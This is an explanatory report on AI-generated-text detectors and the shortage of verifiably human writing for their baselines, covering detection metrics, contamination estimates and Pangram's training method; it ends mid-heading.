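# Uncontaminated human writing for AI-text detectors: whether any remains, and how its origin could be proved

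## How detectors use human writing, and what uncontaminated means

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a large language model wrote or edited a piece of writing. A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment from the ones before it. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, gave the general public access to such models. Teachers now run detectors on essays, websites on product reviews, and some employers on job applications.

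Detectors rely on comparing machine text with human text. Machine text is easy to collect because anyone can ask a model for more. Human text was also easy to collect when a researcher could assume that a person had written almost any news article or forum post. That assumption is hard to check for text published since late 2022, because a model may have written or revised any given page. A detector's human baseline is the collection of texts labelled human that it relies on. The baseline is contaminated if a model wrote some of those texts, in whole or in part. Whether uncontaminated human writing is still available depends on what a detector needs it for and on how "uncontaminated" is defined.

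### Trained classifiers and zero-shot methods

The builder of a trained classifier gathers texts labelled human or machine, takes an existing language model such as RoBERTa, adds a final layer that outputs a single score, and adjusts the model until the score separates the two groups. The builder does not specify which features matter, so the classifier may rely on differences between the groups that have little to do with authorship.

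Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, studied DetectRL, a public collection that researchers use to train and test detectors. Almost 95% of its texts from the model Claude-instant contained a stock opening such as "Here is", usually followed by a description of the task. When they trained a RoBERTa classifier on this material, words from the stock opening were among the ten that most influenced its verdict on a sample abstract. After they removed such phrases from the training data, the verdict depended on a wider range of words. (They call the leftover phrases "contamination", a different sense of the word from the one used here.) The human texts in a training set can mislead a classifier in the same way. If a builder pairs human articles from 2019 with machine articles about the events of 2026, the classifier may learn only to tell the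 years apart.

Zero-shot methods skip this training. They take language models that already exist and use them to measure how predictable a text is. The usual measure is perplexity. A model reads the text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next; for a text of L tokens, the log-perplexity is the average surprise:

log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log(probability of each token)

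Language models tend to write text that models can predict easily, while people choose less likely words, so low perplexity suggests a machine. But a detector has only the text, not the prompt behind it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this "the capybara problem". They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unremarkable given the prompt, but without it the combination of words is very surprising, and perplexity alone would point to a human author.

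The Binoculars detector corrects for this by computing a cross-perplexity as well as the text's perplexity. Cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's predictions for the same passage are when scored by a second, closely related model. The detector's score is the logarithm of the perplexity divided by the logarithm of the cross-perplexity.

B = log PPL / log cross-PPL

An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low if the word choices are about as surprising as a machine's. Human writing averages around 1. The capybara passage scored 0.73, and Binoculars labels texts below 0.901 as machine-written.

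The ratio still measures predictability, which is only indirect evidence of authorship. The US Constitution scores 0.76. It appears so often in training data that language models can reproduce it almost word for word. Hans and colleagues tested eleven famous human texts, and the Constitution was one of three classified as machine-written. They describe the score as an estimate of whether a similar language model could have generated the text. A detector can therefore misclassify a document that is undoubtedly human, and only a test on texts of known origin will show how often that happens.

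### Three jobs for the human baseline

Developers use human text to train a detector's classifier, to set its threshold (the score above which the detector flags a text), and to measure how often the finished detector makes mistakes.

A trained classifier needs human writing for training, choosing a cut-off and measuring errors. A zero-shot method needs it only for the last two. Hans and colleagues describe Binoculars as working "without any training data", which is true of how it computes its score. But they chose its cut-off of 0.901 to give the best accuracy on reference collections of news, student essays, creative writing and medical abstracts, each with equal numbers of human and machine texts. They then needed human texts again to count the errors. A shortage of clean human writing is therefore a problem for zero-shot detectors too, though a smaller one.

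Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set out the last two jobs with unusual clarity. They ran Binoculars on documents from RAID, a public benchmark of human and machine writing in eight domains, and flipped the sign of its score so that higher means more machine-like. They took 1,440 human documents and split them in half. On one half, 720 texts, they found the 99th percentile of the scores, the value that only about 1% of those texts exceed. It came to −0.869, and that became the threshold. Then they applied it to documents that had played no part in choosing it:

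- Of the other 720 human texts, it flagged 6. The false-positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector flags, was 6/720, or 0.8%. Specificity, the share it correctly leaves alone, was 99.2%.
- Of 720 machine texts, it flagged 531. The sensitivity, or true-positive rate, was 531/720, or 74%. The other 26% is the false-negative rate.

The half used to set the threshold has to be separate from the half used to test it. The false-positive rate on the first half is about 1% by construction, however good or bad the detector is. Only the held-out half tests whether that rate carries over to other writing.

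A stricter threshold produces fewer false accusations but misses more machine text. On the original scale, Shill and Nandi's threshold corresponds to 0.869, against the 0.901 that Hans and colleagues published, so a text scoring 0.88 would count as human under one and as machine under the other. The method is the same, but the reference texts differ, and one threshold caps false accusations while the other maximises accuracy. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution should first decide how many errors of each kind it will tolerate. Of the four detectors they compared, only Pangram, a commercial product, could keep false positives to 5 in 1,000 and still catch machine text reliably.

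Researchers also report a figure that does not depend on any threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Binoculars averaged 0.854 in Shill and Nandi's test, but its results varied widely. It separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly and did worse than chance, at 0.430, on one setting of an older model named MPT. A high AUROC also does not guarantee few false accusations. Hans and colleagues found that it is often unrelated to sensitivity when the false-positive rate is held below 1%, the range that matters to a student accused of cheating.

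A low false-positive rate can also be misleading when most of the writing is human. Suppose a university uses a detector with the error rates above to check 10,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-written. The detector catches 74 of the 100, but it also flags about 82 of the 9,900 human essays, so more than half of the flagged essays are human-written.

Showing that a detector has a low false-positive rate takes many human texts. Six flags in 720 texts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 1.8%. Hans and colleagues report results at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000, but their news collection held only 2,500 human texts, so in that collection the rate means no false positives at all. To be 95% confident that the true rate is under 0.01%, a tester needs roughly 30,000 human texts with no flags. At that level, a few machine texts mislabelled as human can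 change the result.

The baseline also has to resemble the writing that the detector will be used on. Shill and Nandi set a threshold for RADAR, a trained classifier, so that it flagged about 1% of human documents at their ordinary length. When they cut human documents down to 50 words, it flagged 61% of them at the same threshold. A baseline of old writing could therefore be uncontaminated and still be unsuitable.

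### Three meanings of uncontaminated

People who ask for uncontaminated human text may want any of three things.

The loosest requirement is that a person, rather than a model, composed the text. A stricter one is that no model edited it either, which rules out machine translation, rewriting for tone and, on a strict reading, grammar correction. The strictest is that no model influenced it. A student who writes every word unaided but has picked up some phrasing from two years of reading chatbot answers meets the first two requirements but not the third.

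Existing schemes differ on how much AI help they allow. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" certificate for books in January 2025. According to *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (Pant, 2025), it permits spelling and grammar help, and brainstorming with a model, as long as a person writes the text. A certified book is therefore not AI-generated, but AI may have lightly edited it and may well have influenced it. Pant, a former technology chief at two American newspapers, objects to the word "contaminated" unless the speaker names the specific worry, such as factual errors, loss of variety or undisclosed help.

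A detector's human baseline is contaminated if it includes text that should count as machine text. How much editing makes a text count as machine text depends on what the detector is supposed to catch. If a school allows grammar correction, grammar-corrected essays belong in the baseline, because the detector should not flag them. Some corrections make little difference to detection. Hans and colleagues ran the detector Binoculars on original and grammar-corrected versions of essays by learners of English, and it classed 99.67% of each as human. We can't infer from that result how it would class heavier rewriting, where a model replaces whole sentences.

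A baseline for measuring false accusations today should probably include people whose writing has been influenced by machine prose. Today's writers have read such prose whether they wanted to or not, and a detector has to judge them fairly. If their writing has drifted towards a model's style, a baseline free of that influence will make the detector look safer than it is, because it leaves out the people most likely to be wrongly accused. Such a baseline would still be useful to a historian of the language.

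Whether uncontaminated writing remains depends on what "uncontaminated" means. People still write without generating text, but this is hard to prove. Writing that AI hasn't edited is scarcer and harder to verify, now that word processors and email programs offer to rewrite sentences. Writing free of AI influence may exist only in old documents or among people who have had little contact with AI-generated text.

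### The circularity

Someone who wants new human text could try to collect recent writing and remove the machine-made part. That requires a detector, and a detector needs texts that somebody has already sorted into human and machine-made.

If half of 10,000 new essays were machine-written, Binoculars, with the error rates that Shill and Nandi measured, would remove about 3,690 of the 5,000 machine essays and about 40 of the 5,000 human ones. About 6,270 essays would remain, and about a fifth of them would be machine-written. Testing Binoculars on this filtered set would not reveal the remaining machine text. Its false-positive rate would be exactly zero, because it would already have removed every essay it would flag.

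A more accurate detector would leave less machine text in the filtered set. Jabarian and Imas measured error rates near zero for Pangram, and if those rates held for new essays, the filtered set would be nearly clean. But checking whether they hold requires new essays whose authorship is known without relying on a detector. This circularity affects only the human half of the comparison, since a researcher can always generate machine text and label it correctly. Establishing that a person wrote an essay requires evidence other than its wording: a date, a witness, or a record of the writing process.

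### The low-background steel comparison

The date is the simplest such evidence, and writing that predates AI-generated text is often compared to "low-background" steel, made before the first nuclear tests in 1945. Steelmakers blow air, or oxygen taken from air, through molten iron. After the tests, the air carried traces of radioactive fallout, and some of it ended up in the metal. This can spoil the readings of instruments built to detect very faint radiation, so engineers looked for older steel, often from old ships. Pant mentions a shielded room in Richland, Washington, built with steel from the hull of the battleship USS Indiana.

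On 5 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald compared pre-2022 data to this steel. In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, set up the site lowbackgroundsteel.ai to list collections made before machine-written text spread. One entry is the Arctic Code Vault, a copy of public software code from 2 February 2020. The comparison suits detectors especially well because the old steel was also used in measuring instruments.

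Builders of language models also want uncontaminated human writing, because a model trained on the output of earlier models can lose rare cases and accumulate errors, which is known as model collapse. Toohey (2026) reports in *AI companies are buying up old books to escape their own AI slop* that AI firms buy pre-2022 printed books in lots of 1,000 to a million. Pant's review of the experiments reports that models got worse when generated text replaced all or most of the original data, but that in another set of experiments they did not get worse when generated text was added to the original data.

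The comparison with pre-nuclear steel fails in several ways. Atmospheric testing largely stopped after the 1963 treaty, radioactivity in the air fell, and ordinary new steel is now clean enough for most purposes. For more demanding uses, Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* (2026) treats newly made low-background metals as practical alternatives to salvage. By contrast, what models wrote in 2024 will stay in the archives, and no physical process will lower the share of machine text in what people publish next year.

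An instrument can measure a steel plate's radioactivity directly, whatever the plate's history. No comparable instrument exists for prose, so prose has to be judged by its date more than steel does, although the date is weaker evidence for prose. The Associated Press was publishing automated earnings reports by June 2015, as Pant points out, and a person may write an article in 2025 without any help.

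Old prose, unlike old steel, also becomes less useful with age for a detector that has to judge new prose, because subjects, vocabulary and writing habits change. An essay from 2019 may be completely uncontaminated and still be a poor guide to how often a detector will wrongly flag students' work in 2026.

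## The case that no new text can be guaranteed human

Several researchers have concluded that nobody can gather a large body of recent writing and guarantee that people wrote all of it. They argue that machine text has reached almost every source of new writing, including paid ones, and that nobody can remove all of it afterwards by testing the wording.

### The end of wordfreq

The software library wordfreq reports how often words occur in more than 40 languages, based on text from books, news, Wikipedia, social media and the open web. In 2024 its creator, Robyn Speer, announced in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* that the data would remain a snapshot of language up to 2021. "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans," Speer wrote.

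Speer's example was the word "delve". ChatGPT uses it so much more than people do that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold, according to an analysis by Philip Shapira. A linguist who consulted an updated frequency table would conclude that English speakers were using the word more, when most of the increase came from ChatGPT.

The web contained plenty of junk before 2022, and wordfreq coped with it. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has 'polluted the data'* quotes Speer as saying that the older spam was manageable and often identifiable, whereas model output "masquerades as real language with intention behind it". A page stuffed with repeated keywords looks unlike ordinary prose, so a programmer can write a rule to drop it. But developers train language models to produce text that resembles ordinary prose, so a rule strict enough to drop all of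 the models' output would also drop some human writing.

Contamination was only one of Speer's reasons. Twitter and Reddit had also stopped giving researchers free data, and Speer no longer wanted to work in a field that generative AI had taken over. Speer gave no estimate of how much of the web was machine-written, and in 2024 there was little to cite. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) provided one of the early figures. Two detectors, set to flag 1% of Wikipedia articles from before GPT-3.5, flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles. Researchers have since measured much larger samples.

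### How much of the web is machine-written

Two studies from 2026 used web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) used Open Pangram, a free detector from the company behind the commercial Pangram, to test 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT and 10% of those in the July 2026 snapshot.

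Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. For English-only pages, growth rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year. If that pace held, half of English-only pages would contain AI-generated or AI-edited text by early 2028.

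Pew's 10% is the raw share of pages flagged as machine-written, whereas Visokay and colleagues correct for their detectors' errors, which they estimate from pages older than 2022 and from labelled test texts. This correction explains only a little of the gap between 10% and 32.8%. Both teams relied mainly on the same free detector, and if it missed as much machine text in Pew's sample as it did in the other team's tests, Pew's figure would rise to only about 13%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the different cut-offs the teams chose and the different text they gave the detector. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of it, while Pew used the whole body text. Because of these choices, the true level is less certain than Visokay and colleagues' narrow range of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests, but both studies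 show a steep rise.

Much of the web is old, so the share of all pages that a detector flags understates the problem for someone collecting new text. Pew Research Center's methodology describes an attempt to separate new pages from old ones using the publication dates in their code, which 10% to 15% of the sampled pages had. The detector flagged 35% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot that were dated after ChatGPT's release. Pages with dates are not a random sample, and sites that automate their publishing may be more likely to include them.

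Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled new websites from the Internet Archive. They drew 33 monthly samples of English-language sites, from August 2022 to May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. By mid-2025 their detector, a commercial version of Pangram, classed roughly 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from essentially none before ChatGPT. The match with Pew's 35% is partly luck, since Pew's figure covers pages published at any time between late 2022 and mid-2026, while this one covers new websites in 2025.

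According to Visokay and colleagues' summary of work by the marketing firm Graphite, nearly half of newly published English-language articles were written mainly by models, and that share stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. The machine-written share of the whole web can still rise, because new pages are being added to older ones that contain less machine-written text. But the level share among new articles is a reason to doubt that machine-written text will keep growing at its present speed until it makes up almost everything.

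Machine text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. They found machine text on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes Wikimedia, Harvard and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom group, made up of small businesses, local clubs and personal sites. The most affected pages are therefore the ones where anyone looking for the writing of ordinary people would expect to find it.

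None of these figures covers writing behind a login, and the 500-character minimum excludes most individual comments and reviews. The studies give no estimate for short social media posts.

### Paid and edited sources

A researcher who distrusts the open web might pay people to write new text. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, was for years the standard place to do this.

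Around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West tested whether paid workers were submitting machine-written text (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They paid workers a dollar each to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words and received 46 distinct summaries. They then trained a classifier specifically for this task, using ChatGPT's summaries as the machine examples. It labelled 21 of the 46 as machine-written at a cut-off of 50% probability and 15 at 98%, which gives the published range of 33% to 46%.

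The team had also recorded keystrokes, which showed that workers had typed only five of the summaries without pasting anything. The classifier labelled all five human. The summaries it labelled synthetic mostly shared little wording with the original abstract, so the workers had probably not just pasted in pieces of it. With 46 texts the estimate is rough, and summarising is a task that models do easily. Veselovsky and colleagues called it a "canary in the coal mine". For human training examples they relied on older writing, using the original abstracts and 128 summaries that workers had written for an earlier version of the task, published in 2019.

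Later work shows how much model use depends on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on MTurk and on Prolific, a rival aimed at academic researchers, in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who copied a survey question and pasted in ten or more words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once per open question, and anyone who admitted to using a model. This flagged 41 of 49 participants (83.7%) on MTurk and 4 of 50 (8%) on Prolific.

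Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and flagged none of them. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it is weak evidence. The difference between four flagged participants and none could easily be chance, and zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The method would also miss anyone who retyped a model's answer by hand. Asking participants is also a weak check, because nobody on Prolific admitted to using a model, including the four flagged for copying and pasting.

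Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for a further 51 MTurk workers, but estimate that at least 27.5% may still have used a model. The keystroke record was missing from 13.7% of the responses, which suggests that some workers had disabled the tracking code. One worker in this group, asked whom they would like to have dinner with, submitted 72 words in praise of the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. Others gave one-word or irrelevant answers, which may well have been human but are no use as a sample of human prose.

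Other researchers have had the same problem. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly specialists in language processing, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 had noticed model-written ones. That is a share of researchers, not of answers, and it may be too low, since 60% of those with more than five years' experience had noticed some. Six of the 44 had kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them.

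Researchers also disagree about the signs of model use. Nearly two-thirds of the 44 had treated unusually fast completion as a clue. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected model users took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes versus six), though the difference was not statistically significant. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliably separating human from model-assisted answers in this setting is "not yet feasible". Nine of their respondents reported using generative AI to fill in parts of the questionnaire.

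Newspapers might seem safer, because they have named authors and paid editors. They are also a common source of human examples for detectors. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture, 9.1% in total. False positives cannot explain this. At the rate of 0.08% that Jabarian and Imas measured for Pangram, they would account for about 150 articles, and Pangram flagged about 17,000. (Some members of the team work for Pangram, but a competing detector, GPTZero, agreed with it on 88% of a sample of 1,000 articles.)

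Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, it flagged 0.7% of news articles and 4.5% of opinion pieces, many of them by prominent guests. A byline is therefore a poor guarantee of human writing. So is the absence of an AI notice, since Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI. Of the newspapers that published them, 186 had no public policy on AI use.

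### Why filtering cannot give a guarantee

A collector could accept that every source contains some machine text and try to remove it with a detector. How much remains depends on the prevalence, π, which is the share of machine text before filtering, and on the detector's two error rates. The contamination after filtering, ε, is

ε = π(1 − sensitivity) / [π(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) × specificity]

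The numerator is the machine text that the detector misses. The denominator adds the human text that it correctly passes as human, so it is all the text the collector keeps.

Visokay and colleagues estimate π, the share of pages containing machine text, at 0.328 for English web pages. They report that the detector Open Pangram had a sensitivity of 0.725 on fully machine-written English test texts. On English-only pages from before 2022, it had a false-positive rate of 4.5%, which is a specificity of 0.955. At these rates, 3,280 out of 10,000 pages would contain machine text, and the detector would miss 902 of them. It would also wrongly discard 302 of the 6,720 human pages. The collector would be left with 7,320 pages, of which 902, or about 12%, contain machine text.

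Pangram 4, a commercial detector from 2026, is more accurate. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, and Visokay and colleagues' figures for the RAID benchmark imply that it catches about 87% of machine text. At those rates, it would miss 426 of the 3,280 machine pages and discard, on average, less than one human page. About 6% of the remaining pages would still be machine text. To bring that share below 1%, even a detector that never flagged human writing would have to catch about 98% of machine text.

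In the formula, ε is zero only if the detector misses no machine text or there was none to begin with. A collector cannot establish either condition from the wording of the pages. Even a perfect score on a test set would apply only to the models and kinds of editing in that set, and most of the machine text in RAID comes from models from around 2023. This is the strongest argument that nobody can guarantee that new text is human, because it does not depend on how good today's detectors are.

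The machine text that remains is also unrepresentative, because it is all text that the filter missed. Which text gets through depends on the detector. Open Pangram flagged 94% of essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model, while Binoculars flagged 34%. A collector who filtered with Binoculars would keep about two-thirds of such texts and label them human.

Detectors tend to miss the same texts, which limits the benefit of adding a second one. On RAID, Open Pangram missed 28% of the machine texts, and Pangram 4 missed 36% of those but only 4% of the texts that Open Pangram caught. Using both would reduce the contamination in the English example from 6% to about 5%, whereas it would fall below 2% if their misses were unrelated. Both detectors come from the same company, which may be why their misses overlap so much, but Visokay and colleagues also found some overlap between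 Open Pangram and Binoculars, which work in quite different ways.

Filtering also changes the human part of the collection. The 302 human pages that Open Pangram discards in the example are the ones that look most like machine writing, and it discards some kinds of page far more often than others. It flagged 28.5% of human-written pages from before 2022 that combined English with another language. Visokay and colleagues found that its false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that it was partly reacting to page templates. A collection filtered this way would contain too few examples of the human writing that a detector is most likely to mistake for machine writing.

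### How much contamination matters

A collection can still be useful without a guarantee that all of it is human. Even the highest estimate for the whole web leaves two-thirds of English-only pages free of machine text. Chemists and opinion pollsters routinely work with imperfect samples, as long as they have a good estimate of the imperfection. A baseline known to be 1% machine text may be good enough for training a classifier, and researchers may be able to allow for that 1% when measuring errors.

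Contamination also falls quickly when the source starts cleaner. The table applies the two sets of error rates from the English example to Visokay and colleagues' August 2026 estimates for different kinds of web address.

| Source | Machine text before filtering | After Open Pangram | After Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-only pages | 32.8% | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| .com | 29.5% | 10.8% | 5.2% |
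| .org | 14.6% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

These figures are rough, because the address categories include pages in other languages, where both detectors miss more machine text. Pew's raw counts are lower, at around 1% for .edu and .gov in 2026. News reporting at the three large newspapers, where Pangram flagged 0.7%, would contain less machine text than any category in the table. Perhaps one article in a thousand would still contain machine text after filtering with Pangram 4.

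This is a good answer to the claim that no usable new text remains, and Speer's remark that nobody has reliable information about human usage after 2021 now looks too strong. It is a weaker answer to the narrower claim about guarantees, because the estimate of the remaining share is only as reliable as the numbers in the formula. Across the test collections that Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram's sensitivity to generated or edited English text ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. With prevalence held at 32.8%, the contamination left in English-only pages could therefore be anywhere from zero to 15%. Contamination is also rising in the cleaner sources. On .gov pages, the estimated share of machine text rose from 2.5% in early 2024 to 5.8% in August 2026.

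How much contamination is tolerable depends on how the text will be used. One machine text in a hundred would hardly affect a table of word frequencies. But in a test for false-positive rates as low as 0.01%, correctly flagged machine texts could far outnumber the human texts flagged by mistake.

The reply is weakest for the kinds of writing that detectors usually judge. Government pages and news reports from large papers are relatively clean, but they are very different from student essays, product reviews and job applications. A tester needs recent human examples of these, but the people who write them tend to have both a reason and the opportunity to use a model. Unless the tester commissions such writing under observation, they have to choose between recent text that resembles the target but may be contaminated and cleaner text that resembles it less.

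## The case that writing from before ChatGPT is enough

Companies that build detectors mostly train them on human writing from before ChatGPT. They generate machine text to compare it with, and generate more whenever a new model comes out. This practice implies that people's writing changes slowly enough for the same human text to remain usable, as long as the machine text is kept up to date. If so, the shortage of clean recent human writing is no obstacle to training a detector.

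Pangram has explained this approach more fully than its competitors. It says its known human text dates from 2021 or earlier and that "this works well for now", but it expects to have to adjust as language changes.

### Training on mirrored pairs

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram trained its first detector. The company started with a pool of about 28 million human documents. For each document it used in training, it had a language model write a "synthetic mirror", a document on the same subject and of about the same length.

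To mirror a student essay, they ask a model to suggest a title for it, then to write a new essay with that title. For a review, the prompt gives the star rating, business name and word count. For a Wikipedia article, it may also include the opening sentences, which brings the model's style closer to the original's and makes the two texts harder to tell apart. They instruct the model to leave titles and word counts out of its output, and they filter out stock openings like those that Dingfelder and Riess found in DetectRL.

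Pairing removes the subject as a clue. If every human text about beekeeping has a machine text about beekeeping beside it, half of the training texts on beekeeping are machine-written, and the same is true of any other subject:

P(machine | subject) = 1/2

A classifier that guessed from a text's subject would do no better than chance, so training doesn't reward it for doing so. The same is true of the period a text is about. A human article on the 2019 election is paired with an AI-written mirror on the same topic, so a mention of 2019 doesn't help the classifier tell who wrote the text.

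Pairing balances only the features that the prompt carries over. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Emi (2025) describes an early failure with a public Wikipedia dataset that Pangram used, in which the phonetic spellings of people's names were oddly formatted in the human articles. The classifier learned to rely on that formatting. It did very well on held-out articles from the same dataset, which had the same flaw, but badly on articles that staff had collected by hand. Pangram now tests each version on hand-checked sets of about 1,000 texts each, as well as on held-out sets of up to 10 million.

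Mirrored pairs took the first classifier only so far. Its accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 texts per genre and would not pass 98% even with a million texts in total. Most pairs are easy to separate, so an extra pair usually teaches the classifier nothing. Emi and Spero therefore searched for human texts that it got wrong, a method known as hard-negative mining ("negative" here means human):

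1. They trained a classifier on about 40,000 texts per genre, including mirrors.
2. They ran it on the whole pool of human documents and collected the ones it flagged.
3. They took up to 10,000 of these false positives from each genre, generated a mirror for each, and added both to the training set.
4. They trained a new classifier on the larger set, and repeated the process until a round brought no improvement.

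The method works only if the pool is human-written. In a pool of recent web pages, many of the flagged texts would be machine-written, and labeling them as human in the training set would teach the classifier to classify machine text as human. This is a strong practical reason to prefer old text.

The pool also has to be enormous, because mistakes become rarer as the classifier improves. The first classifier wrongly flagged 1.81% of reviews, or about 270,000 in a pool of 15 million. At the final rate of 0.02%, the same pool would yield only 3,000 mistakes. Nobody could collect that many reviews by watching people write them. The table gives false-positive rates for some of the genres, measured on texts that Emi and Spero excluded from the mining.

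| Genre | Human texts in the pool | FPR before mining | FPR after mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 15,000,000 | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Books | 7,000,000 | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| Scientific papers | 3,000,000 | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| Wikipedia | 1,000,000 | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| News | 500,000 | 0.55% | 0.001% |
| Learners' English | 165,000 | 1.44% | 0.01% |
| Student writing | 23,000 | 0.75% | 0.04% |

Student writing had too few examples to mine, because at a rate of 0.75% the first classifier would have flagged only about 170 of the 23,000 pieces. The rate for student writing fell anyway, according to the table, although Emi and Spero describe it as unchanged in their text.

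### What the companies disclose

Pangram's later documents give less detail about dates. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), a summary of that version's training and tests, lists the genres of human text and states that Pangram owns or licenses all of it, but gives no years. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) names some sources in the training set, including Project Gutenberg (a library of out-of-copyright books), self-published books, two Reddit forums, and Lang-8, a website where language learners posted writing for correction.

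GPTZero discloses much less about its training data. Its *What data did you train your model on?*, last updated in September 2025, mentions "millions of documents" from creative writing, science, blogs, news and other fields, but gives no dates and names no sources. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, describes a third commercial detector, Originality.ai, as a classifier trained on a large labelled collection of human and machine writing, but doesn't say how old that collection is.

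The case that old text is enough therefore rests mainly on Pangram. GPTZero's accuracy doesn't support it if GPTZero has been adding recent human text. Outsiders' only evidence for Pangram's cut-off date is the company's own statement.

### Accuracy on old human text

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version of Pangram released in July 2026 flags 0.0041% of human texts, or about one in 24,000, and misses 0.34% of machine texts. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026), that is 14 times fewer false positives and six times fewer misses than the previous version.

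Kharisma, who works for a company that sells AI writing software, reports in *Pangram 4 review* (2026) that the detector's false-positive rate comes from a million English samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and its miss rate from about 520,000 texts by 26 models. Kharisma gives no dates for the web samples, but they can't be an ordinary selection of current pages. If even one in a thousand had been machine-written, Pangram 4 would have flagged nearly a thousand of them, but the published rate implies about 41 flags. Either the pages are old or Pangram filtered them first, and filtering with a detector would make the result partly circular.

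Glickenhaus and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.9916. A detector with the two error rates above should score at least 0.996, so this number probably comes from a harder test or a different scoring method.

Jabarian and Imas, at the University of Chicago, ran an outside comparison of detectors in 2025. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. Pangram flagged none of the human novels, blogs or résumés as AI-written, and less than 1% of the human passages in the other genres. GPTZero's highest rate was 2.4%, on Amazon reviews, and Originality.ai's was 2.2%, on restaurant reviews. An older open classifier based on RoBERTa flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

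Those rates make all four detectors look more accurate than they are, because for each genre Jabarian and Imas picked the threshold that best separated the same passages on which they then counted errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so a school or publisher that uses one threshold for every genre would get slightly different results. Pangram still made almost no errors on medium and long passages when Jabarian and Imas imposed other thresholds.

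Later tests used the detectors' own settings. In June 2026, Epoch AI tried three of them on 495 passages that 99 established writers had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English documents whose human authorship they trusted, and it flagged none. (One member of the team works for Pangram.)

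Even these samples are too small to confirm a rate of 0.0041%. Kharisma calculates that a tester would need about 73,000 human texts without a single flag. In the largest outside sample, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 old web pages. It flagged two, which is compatible with the company's figure but also with a rate nearly nine times as high. The tests do establish that the best detectors wrongly flag far fewer than 1% of ordinary, reasonably long English texts from before 2022.

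### Keeping the machine half current

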